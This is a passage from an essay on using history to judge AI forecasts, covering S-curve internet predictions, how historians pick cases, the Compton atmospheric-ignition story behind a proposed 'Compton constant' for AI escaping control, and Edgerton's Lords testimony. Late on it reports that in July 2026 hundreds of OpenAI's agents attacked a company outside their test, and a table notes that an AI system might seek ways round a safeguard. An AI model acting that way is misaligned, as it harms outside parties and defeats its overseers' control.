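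Effects on output are much smaller so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Programmers probably use AI more than any other profession. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised their coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

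One would expect this pattern if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that later stages hold back earlier ones. It favours their view only slightly, because people who expect rapid change also expected the first agents to have modest effects. The two views differ more about the next few years. If output per hour across the whole American economy grew by 5% a year for several years before 2035, as the comparable measure did in manufacturing in the 1920s, it would be hard to maintain that AI's effects take decades. If most firms used capable agents by 2030 but output per hour were still growing at its ordinary rate in 2035, that would be strong evidence against the claim that software removes the delay.

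Neither result would be much evidence about laboratory accidents or attacks by criminals, who don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

### The internet and the 72% ceiling

Some scholars doubt that evidence can settle this kind of disagreement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasts, while weak skeptics forecast less dramatic change.

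Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate? They hold that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof" and rest on beliefs about how history works, so technical experts have less authority on these questions than governments assume. They want philosophers and historians to join the debate.

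One of their examples is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks anything growing under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. The growth rate on such a curve is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the initial rate, *N* the present level and *K* the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of *r*, so an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential one in early data. Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will level off.

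But in 2005, when 68% of Americans were online, Modis also fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72%. By Asymco's figures, American use had reached 81% by 2012, so the forecast failed within seven years. Fisher and Severini report that use is now about 92% and still rising.

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) also said that the share of people online outside the United States and Europe, then 8%, would not grow significantly for a couple of decades. That forecast failed just as quickly. Asymco estimates that 2.5 billion people worldwide used the internet at the end of 2012. Even if every American and European had been online, that would leave almost 1.5 billion users among the world's other 6 billion people, or about 24%.

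Fisher and Severini use the forecast to question whether S-curves apply as widely as Modis believes. They accept that S-curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, such as a percentage of a population, but doubt that the curves suit the history of technology as a whole. A stronger objection is that Modis's method failed on the kind of problem that suits it best, since internet use is a percentage of a population.

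The failure also counts against Fisher and Severini's claim that such disagreements are beyond proof. Modis predicted a specific level for a specific quantity, and later data showed that he was wrong. He had called the forecast notional and allowed that new data might change the curve, which comes close to an escape clause, but 72% was still wrong. The later figures are consistent with the more general claim that adoption follows an S-curve, since a curve with a ceiling of 95% would fit them quite well. Fisher and Severini are right about claims this general, because a believer can always raise the ceiling.

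Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew Internet & American Life Project, made a better forecast during the same slowdown. In December 2003, the share of American adults online had been stuck at 63% for two years. Rainie predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Internet hasn't reeled in everyone yet* that the internet would eventually become as universal as telephones and televisions, which were in 94% and 98% of homes. He thought this would take at least ten years and perhaps as many as twenty. Twenty years later, use was only a little below that level. Rainie had compared the internet with older technologies, while Modis had extended a curve. Rainie's success is weak evidence in favour of historical comparison, because many people made forecasts about the internet and some were bound to be nearly right.

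The transformationalists have also got dates wrong. Fisher and Severini trace their ideas back to the historian Henry Adams, who derived a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal mining. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil expects something similar in the mid-2040s.

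## What historians of technology say about choosing cases

Henry Adams drew his law of accelerating progress from coal mining, which was growing. Had he looked at America's canals, he would have found a curve that rose and then fell. Historians of technology have complained about such choices for decades. Philosophers such as Pitt worry about how scholars pick cases from the historical record, and historians add that the record is already lopsided.

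### What the record leaves out

David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most histories of technology are histories of invention, which describe when a machine first appeared and then move on to the next one. They leave out failed inventions, which are the majority, and old machines that people keep using. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 is famous for its tanks, but it also took more than 600,000 horses, and Germany used more horses in the Second World War than in the First. Someone who used the history of the tank to estimate when armies gave up horses would be decades too early.

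Edgerton also thinks people confuse how widely a technology is used with how much difference it makes. The difference depends on the next best alternative. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that the American economy of 1890 would have been less than 5% smaller without railways, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight. Other economic historians dispute the figure, but the method would suit AI. If an AI system answers a company's letters, the fair comparison is with a cheap call centre, since the company wouldn't have left the letters unanswered.

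However, a history that weighs technologies by their use also overlooks some important ones. No country has ever dropped a hydrogen bomb on an enemy, yet few technologies matter more to the risk of catastrophe. People who worry about AI mostly worry about events that are rare or haven't happened, which are hard to judge from everyday use.

Thomas Misa, an American historian of technology, complains instead in *Leonardo to the Internet* (2004) that the winners write the history of technology, so later generations see the machines that won and assume nothing else was possible. Accounts of the Industrial Revolution usually feature Manchester, where hundreds of people worked under one roof in steam-powered cotton mills. Anyone who knew only Manchester would conclude that industry required large factories. Misa compares it with Sheffield, whose cutlers and toolmakers sold steel goods around the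 world but worked in networks of small workshops, where a grinder might rent a place at a shared wheel.

Barnett and colleagues compared technological development to a stream running into a valley, and they would have to explain Sheffield's workshops. They could answer that large steelworks arrived there too, in the second half of the nineteenth century. The workshops show that an alternative could thrive for generations, but whether it could have lasted is a separate question, as it was for the electric car.

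The forgotten failures that Edgerton describes support the view that AI is overrated, because they make any promising invention look less likely to matter. People who want to steer AI or hold it back can draw on the forgotten alternatives that Misa describes. Neither historian has counted the missing cases, and it's not clear that anyone could.

### Belief in inevitability

Most historians of technology reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who edited the essay collection *Technologies of Power* (2001), warn their colleagues against losing interest in determinism. Influential people believe it and act on it, so the belief has consequences even if it is false.

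Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), which begins with their remark, gives an example from the 1990s. Americans thought the web was bound to spread and do good, and under President Clinton, Congress largely exempted web companies from taxes and liability. The atomic bomb may be a better example, since the British started their project partly because they feared a German one.

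A race to build a technology is poor evidence that the technology is inevitable. Companies and countries will race if it really is unstoppable, but they will also race if they merely think it is, so a race is about equally likely either way. Separating the two explanations requires a technology that people wrongly thought was inevitable.

The supersonic airliner is a good candidate because belief in it was enough to start a race, even though the planes proved unprofitable. In the 1960s Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States all paid to develop one, partly because each expected the others to succeed. Congress stopped the American project in 1971. The Soviet plane carried passengers for less than a year, and Concorde, the British and French plane, made its last flight in 2003.

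Hecht and Allen's point also applies to people who write about AI. Barnett and colleagues' argument for inevitability may be right, but readers who accept it have less reason to resist the plans of Mechanize, the job-automation company that published it. People who fear AI can similarly weaken resistance to a race between countries when they say it is unavoidable.

### Choosing among historians

Even someone who picked events at random could choose which historians to believe about them. In a 1996 article, *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, the political scientist Ian Lustick argued that theorists tend to treat history books as stores of neutral facts, although historians have theories too, and they disagree. A theorist can often find a historian whose account already contains the theory he wants to test.

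The sociologist John Goldthorpe had made a similar complaint about Barrington Moore's book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy. Moore explained the English Civil War partly by the rise of commercially minded landowners, and he relied on historians who favoured that explanation, although others had been attacking it for years.

A rough calculation shows how much this freedom can matter. Suppose a theory is worthless, and any one historian's account of a case has a 30% chance of seeming to fit it anyway. The theorist examines five cases, and four historians have written independently about each. (These figures are invented.) The chance that all five cases seem to fit is:

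- if he commits himself to one historian per case beforehand: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 1 in 400
- if he may use whichever of the four suits him: (1 − 0.7⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.25, or about 1 in 4

Real historians read one another, so their accounts aren't independent and the true effect would be smaller. But readers can't judge the effect if a theorist never mentions the other three historians.

Writers on AI are especially exposed to this problem because they seldom know the archives, as the long success of Perrin's story about Tokugawa firearms shows. Lustick's remedies include explaining why one trusts one historian over another and relying most on claims that historians of rival schools accept. In the dispute over Cortés, for example, Kokotajlo and his critics agree that indigenous warriors made up most of the army that took the Aztec capital, which is a safer starting point than any account of Cortés's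 cunning.

### Three in a million

A number can change as writers repeat it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers should estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, which it calls the Compton constant. Arthur Compton was the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, he and his colleagues put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000 (3 × 10⁻⁵). The paper says that this estimate led Compton to support the test of July 1945, and that better estimates for AI would have similarly important implications for policy.

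The three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 feature in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes at length. Compton told Buck about a wartime conversation in which Oppenheimer raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen in the sea or nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, and that the reaction might spread. Buck reports that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less."

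Buck's number is a tenth of the one in the AI proposal, and it was first of all the limit of what Compton would accept. She gives it in her own words, though she quotes him directly elsewhere. Compton had already told the story in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), without giving a number. He said there that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that they couldn't explode the air or the sea.

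Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the physicists' reasoning in a Los Alamos report, which IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates to April 1946. Fusion could spread through the air only if colliding nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. The three physicists compared the two rates, assuming the more dangerous value wherever they lacked measurements, and found that the losses were always larger. Above a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, electrons would have lost further energy to light through Compton scattering.

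A ratio of 1.6 is a margin of safety, and converting it into a probability requires knowing how wrong the assumptions might be. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing resembling a risk estimate in the report and no results from which to derive one. The report is dated nine months after the test, so it can't be the calculation that reassured Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that the danger came up by 1942 and that calculations then ruled it out. One of those early calculations could have contained a probability, though none seems to have surfaced.

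Kent infers that Compton probably did give Buck the figure because, as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died in 1962 and may not have cared about an error in a Sunday supplement. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe was also guessing, four decades later, but he thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

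In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presenting it as the probability that the physicists had accepted. Bethe replied that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. His reply was firmer than the 1946 report, which allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called for further work.

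The limit of three in a million was very lax, whoever produced it. Kent calculates that applying radiation hazard policy consistently would require a yearly risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵, even if people placed no value on future generations. The limit is about three billion times as high.

Engels and colleagues use the story to illustrate their proposed definition, which is unaffected by correcting the history. But they also use it to suggest that a numerical estimate can decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead, and that suggestion depends on the story being true. The surviving documents show that an argument about energy reassured the physicists. Nobody has a comparable argument for AI, which may be why the estimates they collect range from negligible to the default outcome.

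People who think AI is safe can also misuse the story by listing it as a false alarm. The physicists who thought of this danger checked it themselves before they tested the bomb, so the episode is a poor argument for ignoring warnings.

### What historians have told policymakers about AI

In December 2017 a House of Lords committee on AI asked Edgerton and two other professors about the stories people tell about the technology. According to the transcript in UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume*, Edgerton objected to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had announced one in 1948, to be driven by atomic energy and supersonic transport. Barnes later decided that the fourth had begun in 1935 and that the world was already in a fifth.

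Edgerton then read out a passage from Harold Wilson, dating from 1963, the year before he became prime minister. Wilson had said that computers already exceeded any human being in memory and judgement, that offices were changing faster than engineering works, and that machine tools could reproduce themselves and might end up controlling people. Edgerton told the committee that, unless there was evidence to the contrary, it should treat most of this talk as "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago."

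The press report made him sound more certain. Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* quotes him dismissing the talk as "just reheated rhetoric from years ago", but omits the word "most" and the condition about evidence. The official transcript may also have flaws, since witnesses had a chance to correct it. But the condition matters because it allows new facts to overturn his judgement.

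Historians also select their cases. Edgerton chose Wilson's speech because it sounded like something said in 2017. When a committee member asked him for an example of misplaced excitement about a technology, he named Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, and said that Britain would have been better off without either. These examples answer the question, but judging how often such excitement is misplaced would also require looking at technologies that succeeded.

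Wilson's speech was also partly right. He said it was easier to program a computer to work out wages than to do an engineering job. The catering company J. Lyons had been running its payroll on a computer since 1954, and over the following decades computers took over much clerical work. But he was badly wrong about machine tools that reproduce themselves, so a historian who checked the speech line by line would find a mixed record.

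The claim that "it has all been said before" is a generalisation from history, and events can refute it. People usually predict an important invention many times before it works, so one would expect a record of failed predictions whether or not the latest prediction is true. On 8 December 1903, Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, as it had on an earlier attempt that October. Anyone who then dismissed powered flight would have been proved wrong nine days later, when the Wright brothers flew.

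Edgerton's presumption was sensible in 2017, when the evidence didn't exist yet and a rule of thumb about hype was a fair substitute. It has since failed for part of what he was criticising. Wilson's 1963 warning about machines escaping human control wasn't based on any incident, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company outside their test. The claim that AI is transforming the economy is much less secure, and evidence that models are dangerous doesn't establish it. In McKinsey's figures, the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings is unchanged, as a historian of slow and disappointing technologies might have expected.

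The Royal Society's *Science in the Age of AI* (2023), a historical review for policymakers and scientists, focuses more on how to choose comparisons. It warns that without a clear definition of technology, people may accept "false and superficial equivalences" between, for example, AI and the microscope. It adopts the historian Jon Agar's definition of a technology as a designed, material means to an end, which includes a paddle but not a swimming stroke. Agar adds that technologies work across scales, such as distance for a bicycle and brightness for a lamp.

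The review considers a proposal that AI is a lens for knowledge, which reveals patterns in more data than anyone could read. Although the idea has initial appeal, the review questions whether knowledge is a fixed scale like brightness, because what counts as knowledge depends partly on how people evaluate it. The review therefore bases its comparison on what AI is made of. Researchers have used the name "AI" for very different methods since 1955, but all of them needed large digital infrastructure and human labour. For this reason, the review takes its cases from the history of computing rather than using the microscope or the printing press.

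This is a proper selection rule because it is stated openly and does not depend on how the cases turned out. It may not be the right rule for every question, though, because whether an equivalence is superficial depends on the claim being made. For instance, Baily and colleagues' point about research tools does not depend on what a compound microscope is made of.

The rule also leaves many choices within the history of computing. The Royal Society uses the millennium bug to show how programmers' decisions in the 1960s could cause problems for institutions four decades later. Others cite it as a false alarm because the predicted chaos didn't arrive, though programmers had spent years repairing the software.

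Technology and Society, an essay published in May 2026, applies Hecht and Allen's point to American politicians. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture warning that AI could wipe out the working class. The essay calls his view of AI "wholly deterministic" because he describes AI as a force acting on society from outside. That seems a little unfair, since the essay also reports that Sanders thinks a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich could change the outcome.

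The essay treats Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt as the model for today's warnings about AI. On this account, an effective warning describes an urgent and neglected threat that crosses borders, and it comes from people with special knowledge, often the ones building the technology. But the essay draws these traits from a warning famous for having worked, and historians such as Wellerstein doubt that it made much difference. In July 1945, Szilard and dozens of other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. This petition is a counterexample because it had all the same traits but changed nothing.

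Historical essays need checking like any other source. This essay describes Germany as already at war in Europe when Einstein signed the letter on 2 August 1939, but Germany did not invade Poland until a month later.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Policymakers will keep using historical comparisons whatever historians think of them, so the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt tried to make the practice safer. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise officials to first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When a past case comes to mind, officials should write down how it resembles the present and how it differs before drawing a lesson.

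One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey from a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The government suspended the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed a paralysing illness. The pandemic never came. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included the lack of antibiotics in 1918 for the pneumonia that often followed flu.

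The method is easy to try on the comparison behind the Compton constant.

| Igniting the atmosphere and losing control of AI | |
|---|---|
| Likenesses | The harm would be worldwide and permanent |
| | The people running the project judge its danger |
| | Nobody can safely try out the worst case |
| Differences | Physicists knew the main reactions and could set limits on them, but AI researchers have no comparable theory |
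| | The first bomb test happened on one day, while companies keep releasing new models |
| | Air doesn't look for ways round a safeguard, but an AI system might |

The similarities are good reasons to want an estimate before going ahead, but the differences suggest that the estimate would be much harder to make and would go out of date with each new model.

Such lists take a few minutes and can stop someone from acting on the first comparison that comes to mind. But they don't show which differences matter, and a person who has already decided can fill in either side to suit himself. May and Neustadt also describe a device that is harder to cheat, which they call Alexander's question. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised the government about swine flu, asked his colleagues what new information would change their minds about vaccinating everyone at once,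 but they didn't take up the question. An answer would have given the government a reason to stop when summer passed without an outbreak.

If Compton really set his limit before he saw the calculations, he answered Alexander's question for the bomb. The proposal for a Compton constant defines the probability to be estimated but sets no value at which a company should stop. A company that adopted it would have to publish that value before making the estimate. Otherwise, it could decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable.
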